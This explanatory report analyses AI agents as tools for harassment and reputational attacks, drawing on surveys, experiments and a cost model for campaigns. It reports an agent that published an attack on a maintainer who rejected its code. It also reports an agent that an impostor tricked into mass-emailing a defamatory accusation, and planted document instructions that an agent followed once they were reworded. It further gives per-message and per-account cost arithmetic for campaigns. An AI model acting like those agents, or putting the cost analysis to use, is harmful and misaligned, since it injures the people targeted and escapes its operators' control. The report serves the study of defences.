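# AI agents as tools for targeted harassment and reputational attacks

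## Targeted harassment, reputational attacks and AI agents

Targeted harassment is repeated hostile conduct aimed at a particular person, by one attacker or many. Attackers may threaten or insult the person, publish their home address or send a stream of complaints to their employer. A reputational attack is the publication of true, false or distorted material about a person to damage their standing. A pressure campaign is sustained harassment or reputational attacks meant to make the person act, stop acting or fall silent.

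Targeted harassment and reputational attacks are much older than artificial intelligence, but they have taken time, because a person had to read up on the target, write the messages, post them and come back the next day to do it again. AI agents can now do much of that work. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) connected to tools, memory and accounts, so that it can take many steps without anyone approving each one. This raises the questions of how much agents reduce the effort needed to keep up pressure on one person, and how well detection, rate limits, operator accountability and refusal by the model work as countermeasures.

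### Where criticism ends

Suppose a customer posts a harsh but accurate review of a carpenter's work. A single post is ordinary lawful criticism. The carpenter may lose some business, but reviews are meant to warn other customers. Now suppose the customer posts the review a hundred times, under several names, on every site that lists the carpenter, and sends it to the carpenter's other clients. The review is still true, which usually defeats a defamation claim, but posting and sending it this way may still be harassment, which depends mostly on conduct.

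PEN America, an organisation that defends writers, defines online harassment as "pervasive or severe targeting" of a person or group through harmful behaviour. A single death threat is severe enough to count, and a "steady drumbeat" of insults also counts, even if each insult would be too slight by itself. The section of the U.S. Code that protects crime victims and witnesses similarly defines harassment as a serious act or a "course of conduct" that is aimed at a particular person, badly distresses them and "serves no legitimate purpose". A course of conduct is a series of acts with a continuity of purpose over a period "however short", so a hundred posts in one afternoon could qualify. It is hard to think of a legitimate purpose for the hundredth review of the carpenter, although the first has an obvious one.

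In a harder version of the example, a hundred different customers each post one honest, harsh review. The carpenter reads much the same page as before, but nobody has harassed anybody. The two cases differ in intent and coordination, which a visitor to the site can't see. *SoK*, a 2021 review by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues of more than 150 research papers and news articles on online abuse, centres its definition on the attacker's intent to harm the target emotionally or to control them by coercion. In the case of a man who had threatened to distribute someone's revealing photographs, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted the federal cyberstalking statute, which also requires hostile intent, along with a course of conduct. Intent is a difficult test to apply to agents, because software can produce the conduct when no human had the intent.

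Intent also distinguishes harassment from spam and political disinformation, which use many of the same tools. Spammers want money from as many people as possible and don't care who those people are. Political disinformation is meant to change what large numbers of people believe, and any harm to individuals is incidental. In practice, the categories overlap. "Pizzagate", a false conspiracy theory that Hillary Clinton ran a child abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria, led to harassment of the restaurant's staff and a visit from an armed man.

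Thomas and colleagues point out that defenders can fight spam and fraud by cutting off the profits, since fake accounts and mass mailings are pointless without profit. Most harassers are not seeking profit, so defenders have to make harassment more laborious or riskier for them instead, which is why it matters so much if agents do the work.

### The forms that abuse takes

Thomas and colleagues sorted online attacks into seven classes according to what each one requires of the attacker.

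| Form | What the attacker does | What the attack requires |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Sends insults, threats or sexual harassment | A channel to the target or an audience |
| Content leakage | Exposes private details or images, such as a home address ("doxing") | Access to the information, and an audience |
| Overloading | Buries the target in messages, notifications or bad reviews | Amplification, often through many accounts or people |
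| False reporting | Files untrue complaints with a platform or the police | An authority that believes the complaint |
| Impersonation | Poses as the target | An audience that believes the pretence |
| Surveillance | Monitors the target's accounts, devices or movements | Privileged access, such as a password or spyware |
| Lockout and control | Deletes the target's messages or shuts them out of accounts | Privileged access |

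A reputational attack can take several of these forms. The hundred reviews of the carpenter fall under overloading, a category that explicitly includes mass negative reviews. A fake profile in the carpenter's name would be impersonation.

The right-hand column roughly shows where agents should matter most. Toxic content and overloading require large volumes of text, which a language model can easily produce. False reporting requires a convincing complaint. Some platforms automatically remove a post or suspend an account in response to complaints, so a false report may cause harm before anyone reviews it. Surveillance and lockout depend on a password or physical access to a phone, which former partners and relatives often have and which a language model does not provide by itself.

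Content leakage falls somewhere in between. An earlier study examined more than 4,500 doxing incidents and found that 90% exposed the target's postal address and 60% a phone number. Attackers sometimes steal such details, but they also find them in legal records and old data breaches. Thomas and colleagues treat public but hard-to-find information as a partial barrier. Patient searching can overcome that barrier, and an agent can keep searching with very little effort.

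### What an agent consists of

A chatbot only responds when someone types to it, so a person who uses one to write an abusive message still has to copy the message, open an account somewhere and post it. Older, scripted bots act without supervision, but only by repeating steps that a programmer fixed in advance. They can still do harm. In 2017 a flood of emails from bot accounts shut down the servers of the news organisation ProPublica, in retaliation for an article, according to PEN America. But a simple script sends much the same message each time, which makes it easier to filter. An AI agent can write every message afresh, read the replies and change its approach.

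In *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment from February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six AI agents and had twenty AI researchers interact with them over two weeks, often to try to break them. Each agent was built around a language model, either Anthropic's Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

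The researchers ran the model in OpenClaw, a free open-source scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and schedule. OpenClaw keeps the agent's persona and instructions in text files and feeds them to the model on every turn. It keeps the agent's memory in other files, a long-term record and a daily log, which the agent can search. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

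The scheduler is the main difference between an agent and a chatbot. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every thirty minutes to work through a checklist, and it can also run jobs at set times. Each agent also had accounts on the chat service Discord and with an email provider, which it could use to contact other people.

These agents were much less independent than the design suggests. They rarely scheduled anything without an order from their owners, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even after an owner had told them to act alone. They also needed a lot of human help to open the email accounts. Models have improved considerably since February, so newer agents may show more initiative. Better models may not solve the account problem, though, because it comes from the email services.

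By late 2026, people no longer need to build an AI agent themselves. OpenAI's Dots, which launched in September, browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on December 2 the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to subscribers who pay $20. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app, and Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) notes that it reached the top of Apple's free app chart after its release on September 8.

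Dots are assistants for finding apartments and chasing refunds, and OpenAI limits what they can do alone. Users must approve every purchase and take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password. People who run OpenClaw decide which limits to keep, and Shapira and colleagues removed most of them.

### The stages of a campaign

A pressure campaign has roughly five stages, which together require labour, accounts and computing. The first stage is choosing a target. Usually a person does this, out of a grudge or a political quarrel, but an agent can also pick a target while doing another task.

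The next step is research into where the target works, what they have said in public, who their colleagues are and what might embarrass them. Researching one target by hand can take hours or days, and most of the work is useless for the next target. An agent with a browser can do much of it unattended. Writing follows, and an agent helps as much by tailoring the text to the target as by producing it quickly. A message that mentions the target's actual projects and their manager's name is more unsettling than a generic insult, and more credible to a third party.

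Distribution means getting the material in front of the target or an audience. Attackers use sockpuppets, fake accounts that pose as independent people, to make one person's hostility look like a crowd's. They may also spread the material over several services at once, because most platforms moderate only what appears on their own sites. Agents probably help least at this stage, since it depends on accounts and on the tolerance of whoever runs the channel. One of the agents in the February experiment could not download a research paper at first because the site used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. Another agent suggested a different link, which worked.

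In the last stage, persistence and adaptation, the agent continues the campaign for weeks, responds to what the target does, and moves elsewhere when a platform removes something. Human attackers get bored or have to go to work, but an agent can run on a schedule and use memory files to track what it has already tried. If agents make harassment easier, they are likely to do so at this stage, because most individual attackers have lacked the attention to sustain a long campaign.

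One agent has gone through most of this sequence in public. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib, recounts that after he rejected the agent's code, it researched him, published an attack on his character and followed it with a second post.

### How an agent comes to attack someone

In the simplest case, the operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, tells it to harass someone or attack their reputation. The agent then saves work for someone who already wanted to do harm. The operator's intent is easy to describe in such a case, though it can be hard to prove.

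An operator can also configure an agent carelessly, giving it a broad goal or a combative persona and access to email and a blog, then leaving it unmonitored. The Shamblog describes people who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done. In the February experiment, an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, but nobody specified when to stop. The agent answered the same emails repeatedly, and it took several days of revised instructions to fix. The replies were harmless, but if they had been hostile, the recipients would have experienced something very like overloading, even though nobody intended to harm them.

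The remaining route is manipulation by an outsider. In a follow-up to the same experiment, Natalie Shapira posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and told it that a man named "Haman Harasha" (Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the Book of Esther) was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She said it was an emergency and told Ash to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but a temporary suspension happened to block the post. Within minutes, members of the lab were asking Shapira about the message. If the message had named a real person, Ash would have sent a defamatory mass email without its owner's knowledge.

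Manipulation doesn't work reliably. Two other agents dismissed an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. In a separate test, an outsider planted instructions in a document that Ash consulted. Ash refused about half the time, but it complied every time once the outsider reworded the instructions. Consumer products face a similar problem because a web page or an email can contain hidden text that the model treats as instructions. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its protections for Dots reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it".

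### Four countermeasures and who applies them

Platforms, the sites and services where the messages appear, do most of the detection. They look for abusive content, automated accounts and groups of accounts acting together. Much of this work still starts with a complaint from someone who has already read the abuse. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* explores an alternative in which platforms would automatically quarantine likely abuse and let the recipient decide whether to look at it. Providers, the companies that develop models or serve them to users, can also detect misuse of hosted models, because requests to those models pass through their servers.

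Rate limits cap how many actions an account, address or program may take in a given time. Platforms and email services limit messages and posts, and model providers limit use of their models. Rate limits are attractive because nobody has to judge whether a message is abusive, but for the same reason they restrict harassers and enthusiastic users alike.

Operator accountability means that the person running the agent bears the consequences. A platform or provider can close their account, a prosecutor can charge them, and the target can sue. HIIG, a German research institute, notes in its discussion of the matplotlib case that the agent itself has no legal personhood and nobody can hold it responsible. All of these consequences depend on identifying the operator.

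Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal rate is the share of such requests that a model declines. Refusal is the only one of the four safeguards that can stop a campaign before any of its content is written. It depends on which model the operator chooses and whether the request looks harmful.

The carpenter's reviews show how much that last condition matters. A model asked for one harsh, accurate review has no good reason to refuse, and the site that receives it has no reason to object. The abuse is visible only when the reviews are considered together. A rate limit can catch a hundred posts from one account, but if they come from a hundred accounts, the site has to work out that the accounts are linked. A provider might notice a hundred similar requests from one customer, but if the operator runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no provider sees the requests.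 Then only the sites that receive the reviews, and anyone who can identify the operator, are left to stop the abuse.

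## Surveys and interviews with people who have been harassed

Online harassment was common before AI agents existed. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,093 US adults in September 2020, about two years before the release of ChatGPT. *The State of Online Harassment* (Vogels, 2021) reports that 41% had experienced at least one of six behaviours online: offensive name-calling, deliberate embarrassment, physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment, or sustained harassment. Vogels counts the last four as severe, and 25% of adults had experienced at least one of those.

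The overall share was the same as in 2017, but the severe share had risen from 18%. Sustained harassment, the closest of the six kinds to a pressure campaign, had risen from 7% to 11%. About a quarter of the people who had ever been harassed had therefore experienced sustained harassment, and human attackers had presumably done most of it by hand. The effort didn't stop those attackers, but a survey of targets doesn't measure how many other people had a grudge and didn't act on it because of the effort. An agent would help those people most.

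Respondents also decided for themselves what "sustained" meant, so the term could cover anything from a bad week with a former friend to two years of abuse from hundreds of strangers.

### How common harassment is now

Figures in newer surveys range from 27% to 77%, mostly because the surveys measure different things. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, runs the annual survey *Online Hate and Harassment*. The polling company YouGov questioned 2,479 people for the 2024 edition, according to ADL's press release. Incogni, a company that sells the removal of personal data from the web, produced *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) with the National Organization for Women. Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping point*, surveyed women in journalism, activism and human rights work for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender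 equality. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, produced *Experiences of hateful content* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogels | 10,093 US adults, September 2020 | Any of six listed behaviours, ever | 41% any, 25% severe, 11% sustained |
| ADL | 2,479 people in the US, early 2024 | Harassment on social media, ever and in the past year | 56% any, ever; 22% severe, past year |
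| Posetti and colleagues | 641 women from 119 countries, August to November 2025 | "Online violence" in the course of their work | 70% |
| Incogni | 10,000 US women, January 2026 | "Online harassment", ever | 27% |
| Ofcom | 4,443 UK adults, February 2026 | Seeing hateful content in the past year | 77% of internet users |

Ofcom's 77% figure does not measure harassment. The 58% of respondents who saw hateful posts every week were not necessarily the targets of any.

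Even surveys of similar people can produce different figures. In Pew's 2020 survey, 38% of women had experienced online harassment, compared with 27% in Incogni's 2026 survey. This gap does not show that harassment has declined, because the two surveys measured it differently. Pew counted anyone who had experienced at least one of the behaviours it listed, and about a third of those people said they did not consider their latest experience to be online harassment. Incogni asked women whether they had ever experienced online harassment. If a third of Pew's 38% had answered no to that question, about 25% would have remained, close to Incogni's figure.

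Surveys define "severe" harassment differently too. ADL found that 41% of Americans had experienced it at some point in their lives, far above Pew's 25%. ADL's definition also includes doxing and swatting (a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home), and its survey came more than three years later, but it's unclear how much of the gap either difference explains.

Comparing a survey with its own earlier editions is safer than comparing it with other surveys, and by that measure harassment has been rising. ADL's figure for severe harassment in the past year rose from 18% in 2023 to 22% in 2024, and Incogni's rose from 23% to 27% between its first and second surveys. Neither rise is good evidence that AI caused the increase. ADL mainly describes a surge of antisemitism after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and lists generative AI as one possible contributor alongside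 weaker enforcement by platforms. Incogni points out that women may have become more willing to talk about abuse, since fewer of them declined to answer.

In Incogni's survey, 41% of women in public-facing jobs had experienced harassment, compared with 31% of women in less visible jobs. Among women in journalism and the media, the figure was 55%. An agent can also find the most material about people in visible jobs. About 40% of the women who had experienced harassment said that someone they knew personally had done it, and 60% said a stranger had (they could choose more than one answer). An acquaintance may already have a motive and private information, and lack only the time, which an agent could save them.

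### What harassment does to people

In Pew's survey, 24% of people who had been harassed online found their latest experience very or extremely upsetting, while 47% were only a little upset or not upset at all. Women were more than twice as likely as men to be very or extremely upset (34% against 14%). These figures cover all harassment, from a single rude reply upwards, so they're a poor guide to how a long campaign affects its target.

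The effects look much heavier among women in public life. The second instalment of *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of the women in the UN Women survey had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression that they connected with online violence. The figure for post-traumatic stress disorder was 13%. Forty-one per cent said they censor themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19% said they do so at work.

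Incogni's much broader sample shows similar withdrawal. Of the women who had experienced harassment, 39% had censored themselves or cut back their activity online, and 44% had deleted or restricted social media accounts. An attacker who wanted to silence them would count this as success. People who haven't been attacked can also withdraw. In ADL's survey, 41% of Jewish adults had changed their behaviour online to avoid being recognised as Jewish, and about a quarter had avoided engaging with content about the war in Gaza because they feared harassment.

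Some targets lose their income. One journalist and community organiser told Posetti and colleagues that she had resigned in December 2023, "unable to cope with the relentless pressure", and was living on rice porridge while she tried to recover. An Indian environmental journalist said she withdrew from investigative reporting after thousands of WhatsApp forwards called her a traitor and local activists confronted her relatives.

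Posetti and colleagues found that 41% of the women surveyed had experienced abuse, harassment or attacks offline that they linked to online violence. Among women journalists it was 42%, up from 20% in a similar survey in 2020. The share of women journalists who censored themselves on social media also rose, from 30% in 2020 to 45% in 2025. Posetti puts more weight on politics than on chatbots, which became widely available between the two surveys. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists*, she says that "the licensing of networked misogyny is explicit" and that women's rights are in retreat worldwide.

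The UN Women survey did not use a random sample. It went out through professional networks, and respondents passed it on to others. Posetti and colleagues say the results are not generalisable. People who have suffered a lot of abuse have more reason to answer a long questionnaire about it, and only 874 of the 1,588 people of all genders who answered the first question finished. The survey also probably misses women who left journalism because of harassment, the most serious kind of case, since they have probably left the mailing lists too. The first bias would overstate how common abuse is and the second would understate it, and nobody knows which is larger.

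Another problem is that the health figures rely on each woman's own judgement about what caused her illness. That judgement may well be right, but researchers can't check it with a survey taken at one point in time.

### How small contributions add up to a large harm

*Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* (2021), by the communication scholar Alice Marwick, draws on interviews with 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine people who worked on trust and safety at platforms. Marwick describes a pattern in which someone in an online community accuses a person of breaking the community's moral rules, and an account with a large following often repeats the accusation. Outraged members then write to the accused person, partly to show that they hold the right values. The target receives all of these messages, though each member may send only one and feel good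 about sending it.

Many people approve of the first step, calling someone out on social media. Pew Research Center's *In a shift more Republicans now say calling people out on social media represents accountability* reports on a survey of 3,554 US adults in August 2025. Only 40% said that people who call others out are more likely to punish someone who didn't deserve it, while a larger share saw the practice as holding people accountable. Someone who believes they are holding a wrongdoer to account is unlikely to notice how many others have already done so that day.

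The target can't do much about this. An apology or a correction reaches only some of the crowd, and blocking one account leaves the rest. Reporting messages to the platform often fails too, because many of them break no rule by themselves. ADL and its partners graded nine platforms on their tools for targets. None met all the criteria, and ADL singles out preventing campaign-style harassment as a weak point.

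Targets can control their own visibility, which probably explains much of the withdrawal in the surveys. They can close the account, drop the subject or take a less public job. The police sometimes push them to do so. A quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had gone to the police about online violence, and 24% of those said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects in public or moving to a less visible role. Only 10% of the women who went to the police said it led to charges.

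In Marwick's pattern, an agent could imitate the crowd with sockpuppets, which requires many accounts, or it could write the accusation and leave the rest to real people, which might need only one account and one persuasive post. The second approach seems easier, and rate limits would do little to prevent it. A human crowd does move on to the next scandal, however, so the attack would not last as long as one run by an agent on a schedule.

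### Volume, duration and the single damaging item

Some harms grow with the number of messages. A full inbox is hard to use for work, and somebody has to read the threats to decide which ones are serious. Volume also makes hostility look like public opinion. Prolonged harassment adds uncertainty about when it will stop, and the journalist who resigned described the harassment as "relentless".

Other harms can come from a single item, such as an intimate image, a home address or a false accusation that appears when an employer searches for the target's name. Posting more copies of a home address does not increase the harm in proportion to their number.

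Incogni's figures allow a rough comparison between a single damaging item and a lot of petty hostility. Among women whose intimate images had been released without consent, 67% said that it had affected their lives severely or significantly, the highest share for any form of abuse. For trolling and harassment in online games, which usually consist of a lot of petty hostility, the share was a little over 40%. The single item tends to be worse, but 40% is still a large share for something that many people regard as a nuisance.

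Incogni's questionnaire has no question about how many messages a woman received or how long the abuse lasted, and Pew's survey records "sustained" harassment only as a yes or no. The two surveys therefore can't show whether a thousand messages do ten times the harm of a hundred, or hardly any more. This matters for estimating the danger from agents because the number of messages is what agents can increase most easily. If distress levels off after the first fifty messages, the extra messages add less harm than one might fear, and persistence over months may matter more.

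Damage done through employers and search engines is even harder to measure by asking targets. A job applicant usually doesn't find out that a recruiter rejected them after reading something nasty in the search results, and a carpenter usually doesn't find out that potential customers went elsewhere for the same reason. These surveys therefore probably underestimate reputational attacks, and they are best at recording abuse sent directly to the target.

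Personal data is a partial exception, because people can often tell when a stranger has their address. In Incogni's survey, 7% of women said they had experienced online harassment because their personal information was available online, and 4% said they had experienced physical abuse for the same reason. Incogni makes money by removing such information, so it has an interest in these results, although the percentages are modest.

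### What targets report about AI

In the UN Women survey, Posetti and colleagues asked women in public life whether, to the best of their knowledge, any online violence or abuse against them had involved artificial intelligence technologies. Of the 558 women who answered, 23.8% said yes, 71.7% said no and 4.5% preferred not to say. The share who said yes was highest among writers and other public communicators, at 30%, and lowest among journalists, at 19%.

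This is good reason to believe that many such women think AI already plays a significant role in online violence against them, but Posetti and colleagues call it strong evidence that AI does. The published results include no "don't know" answer, though an honest recipient of an anonymous message would often have to give one.

It is also unclear what the women counted as AI-assisted violence. The second *Tipping point* report cites the figure in a discussion of sexual images made with AI, but only 6% of the women in the same survey reported deepfakes or other manipulated images of themselves. That is roughly 40 women, compared with about 130 who reported AI-assisted violence. Some of the others may have reported AI-made images under another heading, since 12% had experienced the sharing of personal images without consent. The rest were presumably thinking of written messages, bots, fake accounts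 or perhaps the algorithms that spread the abuse.

Incogni's figures for the general population are much lower. About 1% of all the women surveyed reported AI impersonation, deepfakes, or AI-assisted stalking or monitoring. Of the women who had experienced harassment, nearly 10% chose "AI or bots" as its source, or a little under 3% of the whole sample. Some of those may have been simple scripted bots, and people often call an account a bot because it is repetitive or rude. Incogni's researchers noted how confident respondents were that they could recognize AI or bots, and warned that some of these answers may be wrong.

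Targets probably mistake some people for AI, such as a person who pastes the same insult forty times, and some AI agents for people, such as an agent that mentions the target's colleagues by name. So targets are less likely to report a more capable agent as AI.

Incogni's questionnaire includes two categories that resemble what an agent might do: bullying with AI-generated messages or bots, and mass false reporting by AI. The text of the report gives no overall percentage for either. Even a percentage would not show whether agents carried out the harassment, because a person can generate abusive messages with a chatbot and send each one by hand.

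None of these surveys isolates harassment run by agents. A woman who reports AI-assisted abuse would give the same answer whether a former classmate with a phone app sent her one fake nude or an unsupervised program sent her messages for six weeks. Better wording would separate images from text, but it would do little to identify agents, because recipients see the messages and not the software that sent them.

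### Whether it matters that the sender is a machine

Insults plausibly hurt less when they come from a machine, because the target isn't despised by hundreds of people and software by itself won't come to their home. The crowd in Marwick's interviews hurts partly because it consists of real people, some of whom the target may know. Learning that the abuse came from one man with a script could be a relief.

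Targets can take comfort in the attacker being an AI agent only if they know that it is one, and they usually don't. That comfort also doesn't apply in the same way to threats, because the agent may have an operator who knows the target's address. And targets who do learn that the attacker is an agent lose the usual hope that their attackers will get tired and stop.

There is very little survey evidence on whether harassment affects people more when it comes from AI. In Incogni's survey, more than 80% of the LGBTQ+ women who had been harassed with AI-generated messages or bots said it affected them severely or significantly. Of the women who reported AI-assisted stalking, 66% said the same, almost the same share as for intimate images. But so few women reported AI-enabled abuse that these percentages must rest on small numbers, and people may be more inclined to suspect AI when an attack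 has been especially bad. Incogni also did not compare similar messages from human and machine senders, so its figures can't show whether the use of AI made the harassment worse.

Whether the sender is a person or software probably matters less in a reputational attack than in other kinds of harassment. The harm comes through employers, clients and neighbours, who react to the accusation. They might discount it if they knew software had written it, but they usually can't tell that from a page of search results.

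## A model of what a campaign costs

Surveys of targets can't show how much work an AI agent saves an attacker, but published prices and some arithmetic give a rough answer. The cost of a campaign is approximately the sum of five terms:

**Total cost = S + R + (N × g) + (N ÷ k) × p + (H × w)**

- S is the cost of setup, such as installing the software and writing the agent's instructions.
- R is the cost of research on the target.
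- N is the number of messages, and g is the cost of generating one.
- k is the number of messages an account delivers before the platform suspends it or the target blocks it. N ÷ k is therefore the number of accounts the attacker needs, and p is the price of each.
- H is the number of hours a person spends supervising, and w is what an hour of their time is worth.

Few harassers are paid, so w mostly represents the value of what else they could have done with that time. It may be close to zero for someone who enjoys the harassment.

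### Five thousand messages

Suppose someone wants to send 5,000 messages to or about one person. Writing them by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 167 hours. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $2,500, or 50 cents a message. Someone working on it for two hours every evening would need almost three months.

The wage and the two minutes are guesses, but the cost they imply is close to an estimate for people paid to do similar work. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates from news reports about Russian propaganda operations that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of about 44 cents a post.

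Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Suppose that for each message the model reads 2,000 tokens (its instructions, notes on the target and some earlier messages) and writes 200. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. At those prices, each message costs 0.03 cents and all 5,000 cost $1.50. With Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40 per million, the total would be $120. Either model might refuse the job, so these prices only indicate what such text costs to produce.

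Measured costs are in the same range. In *When LLMs Go Online*, a study from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Kim, Song and colleagues had agents look up computer science professors and write social media posts in their names. With the better models of mid-2024, each post cost two to three cents, or $110 to $150 for 5,000. The posts were much longer than a typical abusive message.

For the other terms, the table assumes that an account lasts for 50 messages and costs 26 cents, and that the person running the agent spends four hours on setup and five on supervision.

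| Term | By hand | Agent with a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Setup (S) | $0 | $60 |
| Research (R) | $15 | $4 |
| Writing (N × g) | $2,500 | $1.50 |
| Accounts (N ÷ k × p) | $26 | $26 |
| Supervision (H × w) | $0 | $75 |
| Total | $2,541 | $166.50 |

The agent cuts the cost by more than 90%, and the attacker's own time makes up about four fifths of what remains. Fable's higher prices would raise the total to only $285. For someone acting out of a grudge, the drop from 168 hours to nine probably matters more than the money, because nine hours fits into a weekend.

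### When accounts cost more than writing

Many platforms verify new accounts by texting a code to a phone number, and a grey market sells access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025: 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. By platform, the global average was about 10 cents for X and Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

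Buying a verification doesn't always produce a working account, though. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a verification priced at 26 cents costs about $1.24 per success at the lower rate. A new account also has no followers or history, and one that has them presumably costs more.

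Good measurements of k are hard to find, and it must vary a lot between an email service that allows messages from strangers and a platform that suspends new accounts quickly. The table therefore shows how many accounts it takes to send 5,000 messages across a wide range of values of k.

| Messages per account (k) | Accounts needed | At $0.26 (US average) | At $1.02 (WhatsApp) | At $4.93 (Japan) |
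|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | $1.30 | $5.10 | $25 |
| 100 | 50 | $13 | $51 | $247 |
| 50 | 100 | $26 | $102 | $493 |
| 10 | 500 | $130 | $510 | $2,465 |
| 1 | 5,000 | $1,300 | $5,100 | $24,650 |

At the US price, accounts cost more than the small model's writing once k falls below about 870, and more than Fable's writing once k falls below about 11. When k is under 10 or so, accounts become the largest cost of the whole campaign, ahead even of the attacker's nine hours. When attackers wrote by hand, writing was the main expense even if they threw away an account after every message, because a handwritten message costs 50 cents, about twice the price of an account.

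Defenders can therefore do more by raising the cost of accounts than by raising the cost of text. Rate limits and suspensions lower k, and rules on SIM cards raise p. With k at 10, paying Japanese instead of US prices would raise the account bill from $130 to $2,465, which is nearly the cost of writing by hand. But an attacker can often avoid high local prices, because a Facebook or Instagram account from a country where accounts are cheaper works as well elsewhere. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, which makes a foreign account easier to notice.

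The work of opening an account may also matter more than its price, since the agents in the February experiment needed a lot of help with it. If each account takes a person five minutes, that time is worth $1.25, nearly five times the 26 cents that a US verification costs. With k at 10, the 500 accounts would take 42 hours. A check that really needs a person would therefore restore much of the labour that the agent had saved, while a check that anybody can pass for 26 cents would have little effect.

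### Why supervision matters more than the price of text

Generating text was already cheap in 2023, when 5,000 short posts would have cost about $12 at the GPT-4 price that Musser used. Musser expected most propagandists to pay people to check the drafts, and found that this labour would cost far more than the computing.

In Musser's model, a person reviews posts two to ten times as fast as they could write them. Reviewing the 5,000 messages would take 17 to 83 hours and cost $250 to $1,250, even if every draft were good enough to send. If only half were, the reviewer would have to read 10,000 drafts and the hours would double. AI saves money as long as the speedup is greater than the number of drafts needed for one usable post. Someone who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

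Harassers can skip most of this. Musser notes that full automation may be good enough when a campaign is meant to distract and the quality of each post doesn't matter. Abuse sent to one person's inbox is similar, because insults don't have to be well written to work. The five hours of supervision is a guess, however, and the total depends heavily on it. If the attacker spends 12 seconds reading each message before it goes out, the campaign costs about $340 instead of $166.50. An attacker who worries that a message could reveal their identity might well do that.

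The formula also has no term for time, so it leaves out the cost of watching a target between messages. OpenClaw's default schedule wakes an agent 1,440 times in a thirty-day month. If the agent reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300 each time, a month costs about $1 with Haiku 5.5 and $19 with the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5. A person who spent one minute on each check would need 24 hours a month, spread across day and night. Few people would do that by hand, so the saving in a long campaign is probably larger than the 5,000-message example suggests.

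### One article about one person

A reputational attack can consist of a single well-researched article rather than many messages. N is then 1, and most of the work is research. If a person spends eight hours reading about the target and two hours writing, the article costs $150 at the same wage.

An agent might run 50 searches and read 100 web pages. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand searches and estimates that an average page is about 2,500 tokens. With Fable 5.2, the searches cost 50 cents, and reading the pages and storing them for reuse costs $2.50. The agent also has to reread what it has gathered. If it does this a hundred times, with half the material in its context on average, that adds another $2.50 at the discounted rate for stored text. Writing notes and the article itself, at 20,000 tokens, costs 80 cents. The total is $6.30, excluding setup, which is already done if the attacker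 runs an agent. If the attacker spends half an hour checking the article, that time is worth $7.50, which is more than the agent's total cost.

Accounts hardly matter in this example. Posting one article takes one account, and it doesn't matter if the platform suspends that account the next day, as long as enough people have seen the article or copied it elsewhere. Rate limits would therefore do almost nothing.

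The agent may make the most difference to people who have weaker motives or many targets, because a person with a strong enough grudge would spend ten hours on an article anyway. Writing articles about a hundred people would take a human 1,000 hours, while using the agent would cost $630.

### How cheap and accurate automated research is

Several studies have measured the research term directly. Kim and colleagues gave agents only the names of ten leading universities and had them collect contact details for computer science professors. An agent built on GPT-4o found 570 professors. It got the email address right for 95.9% of them, the office address for 91.2%, the personal web page for 77.7% and the phone number for 71.4%. On average, the search cost 2.2 cents and took 9.1 seconds per person.

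Those numbers make the agents look slightly better than they are. The researchers measured cost with an agent that could only use a search engine, but measured accuracy with one that could also open pages and follow links. They also counted a detail as found if any of five attempts got it right. And universities publish professors' office addresses, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an agent could find a private person's home.

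In another part of the study, agents wrote emails tailored to 60 volunteers, starting with only an email address. At most 12.1% of the academic researchers said that none of the personal details in an email were right. Among people in other jobs, the figure reached 40.7%, even when the agent could search the web. The target's visibility may explain the difference, since an agent that researches a carpenter may have less to find, or may mix up two people with the same name.

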